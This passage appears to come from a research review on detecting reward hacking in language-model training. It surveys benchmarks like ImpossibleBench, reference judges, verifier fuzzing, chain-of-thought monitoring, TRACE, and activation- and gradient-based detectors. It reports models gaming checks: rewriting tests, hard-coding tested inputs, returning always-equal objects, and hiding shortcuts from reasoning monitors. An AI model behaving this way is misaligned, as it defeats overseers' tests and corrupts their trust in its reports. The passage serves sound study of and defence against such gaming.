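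Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and offer two further pieces of evidence. First, the disagreement was almost entirely in one direction, although a reference that is too strict would produce the same imbalance. At step 600, GPT-4o-mini gave credit where Claude did not on 41.5% of the medical criteria, and the reverse happened on only 2.5%. The answers themselves are stronger evidence. Late in training they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and in the science run all of them reached the length limit.

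### How many answers to check

Suppose a developer samples 200 answers and the proxy credits 30 that the reference rejects. The over-credited share is 15%, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{200}} \approx 0.025.$$

The 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, from roughly 10% to 20%. It accounts for sampling error but not for the reference's mistakes. Lyu and colleagues checked 200 of their reference's verdicts blind and by hand, and disagreed with five. In all five, the reference had rejected a correct answer that was outside a box. A developer can usually find such mistakes by reading the 30 disputed answers.

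The 15% also doesn't show whether training caused the errors. To find out, the developer needs the same measurement from an earlier checkpoint, ideally step 0. The table gives two possible results.

| Over-credited at step 0 | Over-credited now | Change (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 of 200 | 30 of 200 | +1 | −6 to +8 |
| 6 of 200 | 30 of 200 | +12 | +6.5 to +17.5 |

If the proxy over-credited 28 answers at the start of training, it made about as many mistakes before the policy had learned anything from it as it did later, so there is no evidence of gaming. If it over-credited only six, these mistakes clearly became more common during training.

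The over-credited share can rise without gaming, because a policy that gets more answers wrong gives the proxy more chances to make a mistake. The share can also stay flat while the proxy accepts a larger fraction of the wrong answers, which is easier to miss. If the over-credited share stays at 15% while the share of wrong answers falls from 60% to 30%, the proxy has gone from accepting a quarter of the wrong answers to accepting half. Developers should therefore track the false-positive rate as well as the over-credited share.

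Frequent checks produce false alarms. If the checks are independent and each has a 2.5% chance of wrongly reporting a rise, about half of all runs with 30 checks will have at least one false alarm. Lyu and colleagues reduce this risk by requiring a rise at two consecutive checks.

Small samples can also miss gaming while it is still rare. If a sample of 200 answers contains no over-credited ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or nearly four rewarded outputs in a training step of 256. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, patterns with lower exposure than that became dominant.

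### Choosing a reference

A good reference is practical to use regularly and doesn't make the same mistakes as the proxy. The table compares the main options when the proxy is a language model.

| Reference | Cost per answer | Mistakes it may share with the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | Almost nothing | Few, though it rejects correct answers in unusual forms |
| Blind human ratings | Highest | Accepting persuasive wrong answers |
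| Stronger judge from the same family | Often many times the proxy's | Probably the same kinds of error, made less often |
| Judge from another family | Often many times the proxy's | Weaknesses common to most language models |

Exact rules work best for short answers, because a brace or an empty opening never matches the correct answer. Open-ended answers need people or another model to score them. Human raters should not know which checkpoint wrote an answer or how the proxy scored it, and they need enough time to check it.

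An expensive judge can be affordable if it is used only for occasional checks. Lyu and colleagues check 200 outputs every 10 steps, which comes to about 6,000 over a 300-step run, compared with 76,800 training outputs. If the reference judge costs 20 times as much per answer as the training judge, these checks would add about 1.6 times the training judge's total cost, while using the reference judge for training itself would multiply that cost by 20.

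Gaming looks rarer than it is when the reference makes the same mistakes as the proxy. GPT-4o accepts "Thought process:" as an answer on MATH about 22% of the time. If a reference misses 22% of the answers that fool the proxy, a measured gaming rate of 15% corresponds to a true rate of about 19%. If it misses 88%, a true rate of 15% would be measured as less than 2%.

Choosing a second judge that is stronger or from a different developer helps, but doesn't guarantee that its errors will be independent of the first judge's. The stronger and weaker judges in the rubric experiments made similar kinds of error, and the same empty opening easily fools both Qwen2.5-72B and LLaMA3-70B, which come from different developers.

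### Testing the scorer before training

Developers can look for a scorer's weaknesses before training by giving it answers they know are wrong. Software engineers call this fuzzing. It needs no reference judge because the developer already knows the right verdict. The earlier tests that gave judges lone symbols and empty openings work this way. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies the method to verifiers that are ordinary programs.

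Ray wrote deliberately faulty verifiers for arithmetic answers, tool calls (structured commands to other software) and short programs, along with a stricter version of each. A generator then altered answers in set ways, such as giving two contradictory results or printing the expected output instead of computing it. Any answer that the faulty version accepts and the strict one rejects points to a bug. Over ten runs, the strict versions accepted no wrong answers, while the faulty ones accepted 83.2% of wrong arithmetic answers, 86.9% of wrong tool calls and 55.7% of wrong programs.

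Fuzzing also shows which repairs reduce a verifier's errors. The faulty arithmetic verifier accepted an answer if the first number in it was correct. Requiring a marked final answer cut its false-positive rate from 83% to 23%. Adding a check for contradictions then had no effect, but a tighter numerical tolerance removed the remaining errors.

These rates don't indicate how unreliable real verifiers are, since Ray planted the bugs and chose answers that would trigger them. In a more informative test of existing software, the open-source checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten contained the correct value somewhere in the text but not as a marked final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on the required format. Lyu and colleagues' reference uses the same program but gives it only the boxed answer, so correct values elsewhere in the text don't affect the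 result.

A second checker, built on the algebra library SymPy, accepted none of the 60 wrong answers. It accepted 40 of the 100 answers overall, while math-verify accepted 50. Both programs accepted all 40 correct answers, so the difference consists entirely of wrong answers that math-verify accepted, although Ray presents it as a drawback of strictness. Strict checkers can still reject correct answers when the answers are more varied, as the rule-based checkers did in Huang and colleagues' tests. A third program, jsonschema, rejected all 80 wrong tool calls but couldn't parse any of them, so this is no evidence that it can detect a wrong call.

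Ray also ran a simple search that kept whichever answer templates earned the most reward. With the faulty arithmetic verifier, the average reward reached 0.967, but only 15.4% of the answers were correct according to the strict verifier. The search chose from templates that Ray had supplied, so the result doesn't show that a language model would write such answers unaided. Fuzzing measures only the verifier's false-positive rate, so estimating exposure also requires measuring how likely the policy is to produce answers that exploit the verifier's errors.

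### Tasks with no honest solution

If no honest answer can pass a task, the reference score is zero by design and any pass reveals gaming. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such tasks by changing the tests of existing programming problems to contradict the written instructions. Its "one-off" tasks change one expected result, for example requiring a prime-number function to report that 7 is not prime. Its "conflicting" tasks add a test that contradicts an existing one.

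The benchmark has 103 tasks of each type from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and 349 of each from SWE-bench, which uses real bugs in large software projects. Agents could read and edit the tests and submit several times. The prompt told them to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a faulty test.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents rewrote the tests. Others wrote special cases for the tested inputs, counted calls so that a function could return a different output the second time it received the same input, or returned an object that equals any text.

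The rates depended heavily on the set-up, as these results for conflicting tasks show.

| Change | GPT-5 (%) | o3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest prompt instead of a loose one, LiveCodeBench | 92 → 1 | above 85 → 33 |
| Option to stop and flag the task for a person, SWE-bench | 54 → 9 | 49 → 12 |

The option to stop had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated gaming for all the agents but also made them worse at the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that drop in performance, though agents could still write special cases.

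Anthropic runs similar tests. *Reward Hacking* summarises results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. The model gamed 37.5% of impossible coding problems, or 20.0% when instructed not to. The rates for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively. On impossible computer-use tasks, Mythos Preview's rate fell from 13.3% to 3.8% with the instruction, while Opus 4.6's rose from 24.0% to 31.6%. Barnes cites a rate of 35% for Claude Opus 4.5 even when the prompt asked it to report infeasible tasks.

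Some of ImpossibleBench's tasks are broken. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excluded 54 of 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because the changed test files failed to compile, crashed when loaded or lacked a necessary file. Zhong and colleagues had kept a changed SWE-bench test only if it failed both with the known correct fix and with no fix. Broken files also fail in both cases, so this check didn't remove them. If agents never passed the broken tasks, GPT-5's 54% pass rate on conflicting tasks would be about 67% on the working ones. Agents that could edit the tests might have repaired some of the files, so the size of the correction is uncertain.

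*EvilGenie* (2025), another programming benchmark, argues that gaming on solvable tasks is more worrying than gaming on impossible ones, and that ImpossibleBench misses attempts at gaming that don't pass every test. On its own ambiguous problems, it found gaming rates of 44% for GPT-5 and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, compared with about 0% and 5% on ImpossibleBench's LiveCodeBench tasks. The problems differ, but a low rate on impossible tasks doesn't guarantee a low rate on other tasks.

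*Hack-Verifiable Environments* covers solvable tasks by planting a known loophole, such as a file containing the solution, and automatically recording any use of it. Across 12 models, the average rate of loophole use ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The method detects only planted loopholes. Models gamed harder tasks more often, as Thaman also found, whereas Zhong and colleagues found more gaming on impossible versions of *easier* tasks. A likely reason for the difference is that difficulty makes honest work less attractive when an honest solution exists, but mainly makes cheating harder when none exists.

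The same idea works for question answering. Qin and colleagues wrote 169 questions that press for a conclusion the supplied documents can't support. A rubric that rewarded every refusal would look perfect on these questions alone, so they added 48 answerable questions, 36 of which resemble the unanswerable ones.

Not every pass on an impossible task is clearly gaming. *EvilGenie* points out that in many of the recorded cases, the agent corrected a wrong test. This breaks the instructions, but a developer might welcome it if the agent reports the change. In another case, Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop some database code from using outdated option names, but a changed test required one of them. The model kept the old name and cited backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

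Misunderstanding the task probably doesn't explain all gaming. *why do models task game* reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's gaming depended on what it believed about oversight and the grader's ability. Several models also ignored explicit instructions to undo their work after failing to reach a target. The remedy depends on the cause, since clearer instructions mainly help a model that has misread the task.

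## Detecting gaming from text, reasoning and internal signals

Developers without a good reference score can still look for signs of gaming that don't require regrading the answers. Some signs appear in the answers themselves, and others only in the policy's written reasoning or in the numbers inside the model.

### Text statistics

The cheapest checks measure the form of the outputs at each training step and compare it with step 0.

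| Measurement | Sign of trouble | Earlier case it would have caught |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity under a separate language model | Sharp rise or fall | "who in anglicans ?" |
| Share of word pairs that are distinct | Sharp fall | The search query that repeated "ovarian atrophy" |
| Length | Sudden jump or drop | Maths answers that shrank to under 30 tokens |
| Share of outputs with the same first words | Sharp rise | "What is name" |

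For a text of $n$ words, perplexity is

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_{<i})\Big),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the separate model gives each word after reading the ones before it. If that probability is typically 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. Garbled text has a high perplexity, but a loop can have a very low one. Counting word pairs exposes a loop like the one that Hosking and Riedel's fluency reward produced. Ten repetitions of "according to the writings of the church 's founders" contain 89 pairs of neighbouring words, counting "'s" as a word, but only nine different ones.

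These checks work well when the scorer accepts the same pattern for every question. The policy can then score well by always writing that pattern, so most of its outputs change in the same way.

Gaming is much harder to detect when the text is fluent. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained policies with a faulty maths verifier that accepted any negative number. Asked how many ways a student could arrange seven books on a shelf, one policy worked out a total in the usual way and then put a minus sign in front of it. One extra character barely affects any of the four measurements. Counting negative answers would reveal the trick immediately, but a developer would have to think of doing that. The persuasive wrong arguments that fooled hurried readers are even harder to catch by measuring the text, because training made them more coherent.

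Honest training also changes the form of the text, which can cause false alarms. Wang, Joshi and colleagues compared a policy that learned to copy leaked answers with one trained without leaks. Reasoning length and distance from the starting model changed similarly in both, so neither measurement distinguished the gaming policy from the honest one.

### Automated readers of training outputs

A language model can read training outputs and look for patterns that no one listed in advance. Testing such a reader requires runs in which researchers know when the gaming began. CHERRL, the test bed that Wang, Hao and colleagues built, provides them by adding a known bias to the judge's score:

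$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b.$$

$J_{\text{unbiased}}$ is an ordinary rubric score from the language model Qwen3.5-27B. The bonus $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer, such as self-praise, and 0 otherwise. In the main runs, $\alpha$ was 0.5 and the policy was Qwen3-4B.

Wang, Hao and colleagues know how much of each reward comes from the bonus. They date the start of gaming to the step at which the bonus has clearly raised the average reward and the feature has become common among the highest-scoring outputs. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they try 12 combinations and take the most frequent result.

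The table covers the six runs in which gaming occurred. The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful answers. The last two columns give two detectors' estimates of the starting step.

| Planted preference | Task | Odds ratio | Gaming began (step) | Detection agent | Fixed monitor |
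|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Medicine | 1.02 | 68 | 75 | Missed |
| Particular words | Medicine | 0.91 | 91 | 86 | Missed |
| Particular words | Following instructions | 1.09 | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| Three-part format | Following instructions | 0.86 | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Self-praise | Medicine | 0.57 | 460 | 454 | Missed |
| Self-praise | Following instructions | 0.53 | 478 | 482 | 332 |

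Self-praise had the lowest odds ratios and took the longest to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that a feature often found in good answers spreads early because training reinforces it along with those answers. The order of exploitation doesn't fully follow the odds ratios, since the feature with the highest ratio came third, and six runs of one small policy aren't enough to establish the explanation.

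Once gaming began, it usually spread quickly. In every run except the one with the planted format, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The format probably spread more slowly because it was harder to write. Qwen3-4B succeeded only 66% of the time when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

The detection agent is a language model with tools for reading outputs, counting patterns and running code. It sees the prompts, outputs, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. In successful searches, it compares early and late outputs, forms a hypothesis about what changed, and measures that feature at intermediate steps to narrow down when the rise began.

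The agent's estimates were off by an average of 20 steps when it used Qwen3.5-plus. Its largest error, 82 steps, was in the format run, where the change was so gradual that different thresholds put its start anywhere from step 301 to step 443. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, was off by an average of 33 steps with the same model and 46 with Claude Opus. The specialised agent cost about 5 cents per run, compared with $1.56 for Claude Code with Opus.

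The fixed monitor read three examples at each of 16 steps, including the policy's written reasoning, and judged each step separately. It missed three of the six runs, and a version that also saw the scores missed the same three. In one of them, the policy had learned to end its medical answers with phrases such as "feel free to ask". Such phrases are ordinary politeness in a single answer and look suspicious only when a reader notices how much more common they have become.

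All six runs contained gaming, so this comparison cannot measure the false-alarm rate on clean runs. Some early alarms show how such errors could arise. In one self-praise run, Claude Code with the smaller Haiku model treated growing length as the sign of gaming and placed the start 302 steps too early. With Opus, it treated heavier formatting as the sign in the format run and placed the start 180 steps too early.

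Other automated detectors judge finished outputs one at a time. *EvilGenie* found language-model judges highly effective at spotting gamed code, after people reviewed every solution that any detector had flagged. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) uses a simpler method for agents, converting each transcript, including the reasoning and commands, into 128 numbers and applying a linear classifier. On 690 test transcripts, the classifier caught 83% of the gamed ones at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and its AUROC was 94.7%. A language-model judge given the same information cost far more per transcript, and its detection rate was about 21 percentage points lower at that false-alarm rate. However, the two tests used somewhat different honest transcripts.

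Even a 5% false-alarm rate can be too high if gaming is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain gaming. The classifier would flag 83 of them and wrongly flag 495 others, so only about one in seven flagged transcripts would contain gaming. The cheating agents in this test had also received a prompt encouraging them to cheat, so gaming may look different in practice.

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2026) reports that its detection method had a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6% on 1,200 human-labelled language-model examples. About a quarter of the method's alarms were false, and it missed about a fifth of the gaming. It is more useful than those figures alone suggest because it gave warnings before output quality declined.

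### Monitoring written reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering and sometimes openly describe a shortcut. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) had a second language model read an agent's reasoning and flag exploitation. According to Wang, Joshi and colleagues, this monitor did better than monitors that saw only the outcome. Under strong optimisation pressure, however, models learned to game the task while hiding their intent in the reasoning.

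A policy can also use a shortcut without mentioning it, even if training never taught it to hide. Wang, Joshi and colleagues gave policies hints of varying difficulty. An easy hint might state the answer, 12, while a harder one might give it as 3×3+3. A monitor with 72 billion parameters caught gaming with the harder hints, because the policy had to write out the calculation. It did poorly when the hint gave the answer directly or the policy only had to add a minus sign. Larger monitors did better, but the gain from 14 to 72 billion parameters was small. Gaming by stronger policies was also harder to detect.

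Early in training, a model may game a scorer without intending to. In a study of early indicators, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on programming exploits and searched its reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". At an early checkpoint, the reasoning behind 62.5% of 56 successful exploits contained none of these words, compared with 16.7% of 192 at a later checkpoint. The researchers say the early exploits look accidental and the later ones look deliberate. A monitor that searches for stated intentions would therefore miss many exploits early in training, when they would be easiest to stop.

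Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can make monitoring much less reliable, because the penalty may remove the description of a shortcut without removing the shortcut. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example from a small run that wasn't part of any production model. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

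| Measurement | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | 11.2% → 36.4% |

The fall in open discussion could easily have been mistaken for an improvement. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 by the end, treating the 26% rise as a rise in the number of shortcuts. Silent shortcuts would then have risen from 11 to about 46, while acknowledged ones fell only from 89 to about 80. The 61% figure is based on counting words, so it can exaggerate the fall in acknowledged shortcuts.

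In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the scoring process, and discussion of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the model to stop discussing hacking, though the run was small.

Similar accidents at Anthropic prompted an essay titled *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning). It argues that such training can mislead developers about a model's behaviour, for example by making deliberate misbehaviour look like a mistake. The effect could also spread to later models if developers use the model's reasoning to train them. The essay adds that Anthropic's risk report relied little on reading the model's reasoning.

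### Cutting the reasoning short

Wang, Joshi and colleagues propose TRACE, a detector based on the assumption that gaming a task usually takes less work than solving it. If a policy already knows a leaked answer, for example, most of its written reasoning is unnecessary. TRACE doesn't depend on the policy disclosing the gaming in that reasoning.

The method cuts the reasoning off at several points, makes the policy answer immediately, and checks how often those answers pass. If $y_u$ is an answer given after a fraction $u$ of the reasoning and $R$ is the proxy reward, the TRACE score is the area under the resulting curve:

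$$\int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\big[R(y_u)\big]\,du.$$

Suppose TRACE cuts off an honest policy's reasoning at different points, and the policy passes 10% of the time when cut off before the 80% mark and 90% of the time after it. Its score is the average pass rate across the cuts, 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. A policy that copies a leaked answer might pass 90% of the time wherever TRACE cuts its reasoning, for a score of 0.9. TRACE flags a response if it scores above the average for the policy before reinforcement learning.

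To test TRACE, Wang, Joshi and colleagues planted loopholes in maths and programming tasks. In one maths version, the correct answer appeared in the prompt disguised as a problem number. They labelled a response as gamed if the policy failed when they replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one. In the programming version, the prompt contained the solution, along with instructions not to cheat and to disclose any cheating.

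The table compares TRACE with a language model that reads the full reasoning. The policy was Qwen2.5-3B. F1 combines the share of flagged responses that were gamed with the share of gamed responses that were flagged.

| Task | TRACE (F1) | Reasoning monitor (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | Near 1.0 | About 0.7 |
| Programming | About 0.6 | Below 0.1 |

The monitor mainly looked for logical errors in the maths reasoning. In programming, the policy wrote plausible justifications for solutions it had copied, so the monitor found almost nothing. TRACE also scored above 0.8 on maths when only about a quarter of the training problems contained a leak, which is closer to a real dataset with one faulty source.

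TRACE scores can help developers find a loophole they don't know about. Wang, Joshi and colleagues divided the responses into two groups by score and asked a language model what distinguished them. It correctly identified the problem numbers as the source of the leak. When they grouped the responses by the reasoning monitor's verdicts instead, the language model didn't find the leak.

TRACE works by truncating a policy's reasoning, so it can't be used when there is none. In one programming setting, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy stopped writing any reasoning, and Wang, Joshi and colleagues couldn't apply either detector. Neither would work on a policy that writes only a brace, although text statistics would easily catch that output.

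False alarms are likely when an honest policy knows the answer early. It may recognise the solution to an easy problem and keep writing anyway, or guess correctly on a multiple-choice question. Wang, Joshi and colleagues suggest measuring this effect on problems known to contain no loopholes and adjusting the threshold. A policy that already games some tasks before training raises the threshold, which hides later gaming. They also expect that penalising high TRACE scores during training would teach a policy to delay its shortcut until the end of the reasoning, but they haven't tested this.

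### Activations and gradients

A classifier can also monitor the model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while writing each token, and could flag gaming before the answer is finished. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) tested such a classifier on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Falcon, Llama and Qwen families.

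They fine-tuned versions of each model on different mixtures of ordinary instructions and reward-hacking examples. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes activations using a few active features at a time, processed activations from several layers. A linear classifier then estimated the probability of gaming at every token. The monitor averaged these estimates over tokens and layers and flagged a response if the average reached 0.5.

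Wilhelm and colleagues trained the monitor only on the versions with either no hacking examples or nothing but hacking examples, then tested it on the mixtures as well. The table gives its F1 scores, measured against GPT-4o's judgements of the answers.

| Hacking examples in fine-tuning (%) | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10 | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50 | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
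| 90 | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100 | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The scores on the mixtures are encouraging because the monitor had never seen those versions. But a high F1 doesn't rule out frequent false alarms. If 80% of a model's answers contained gaming, a monitor that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.89. The classifier also learned to tell two fine-tuned models apart, so it may have picked up differences in style or subject as well as gaming.

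The signal was strongest early in Llama's reasoning and then faded, whereas in Qwen's it rose towards the end. A monitor that read only the first part of the reasoning might therefore work on Llama and fail on Qwen.

Deliberately training a model to misbehave makes a clean test, but the results may not carry over to gaming that arises from ordinary training. For example, a deception probe that excelled on a planted sleeper agent did little better than guessing on an RLHF policy. Detection doesn't require activations when the exploit is visible in the output. If a policy copies a value from its prompt, a simple text search can find it.

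*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) uses gradients instead. Unlike the gradient norm discussed earlier, which describes a whole stage of training, a fingerprint describes one response. The method calculates how the model's parameters would have to change to make that response more likely, then compresses this gradient into a short list of numbers. It groups responses with similar fingerprints, and a person or model inspects a few from each group to decide whether to label the whole group as gaming. This requires far fewer labels than checking every response, but it assumes that gamed and honest responses produce different gradients. If a group contained both, some of its responses would be labeled incorrectly.

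### Early indicators of rare exploits

All these detectors can find gaming only after it happens. EleutherAI's researchers instead try to predict which exploits a model will learn while those exploits are still too rare to observe reliably. Their method, like the self-internalization gap, uses the model's own probabilities.

They begin by fine-tuning a copy of the model on exploits without any reasoning. When this copy then writes reasoning of its own, the reasoning often leads towards an exploit but still resembles what the original model would write. The researchers give the first few words to the original model and let it finish. They estimate its natural exploit rate by averaging

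$$E(x)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

over many attempts. $E(x)$ is 1 if the completed response $x$ is a successful exploit and 0 otherwise. $p(y)$ and $q(y)$ are the probabilities that the original model and the copy, respectively, would write the opening $y$. The ratio corrects for using openings that the original model would rarely choose. For example, if each opening is 10,000 times less likely under the original model and half of them lead to exploits, the estimated exploit rate is 0.005%.

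The estimates did not measure the exploit rate accurately. At the first checkpoint, the method estimated a rate of 3 in a billion, but the measured rate was about 3 in 10,000. At a later checkpoint it estimated 1.4, which is impossible for a probability. The early estimates were probably too low because the openings all led towards deliberate exploits, while most real exploits at that stage followed innocent-looking reasoning.

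The trend in the estimates was much more useful. The researchers used it to predict whether the model's rate for each type of exploit would eventually exceed 10%. With checkpoints from only the first five or six training steps, the method's AUROC was 90%. Adding a checkpoint from around step 13 raised it to 100%. Openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave AUROCs of only 27% and 52%, and tracking the probability of example exploits directly did no better than chance.

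EleutherAI's researchers warn that this prediction task was unrealistically easy. They taught the model its exploits by fine-tuning it on examples, not through reinforcement learning. All six cases where exploitation emerged came from that model, while eight of the ten negative cases came from models trained on other data. The method could therefore have scored well largely by recognising which model had trained on exploits. Only the other two negative cases tested whether it could tell which exploits the same model would learn.
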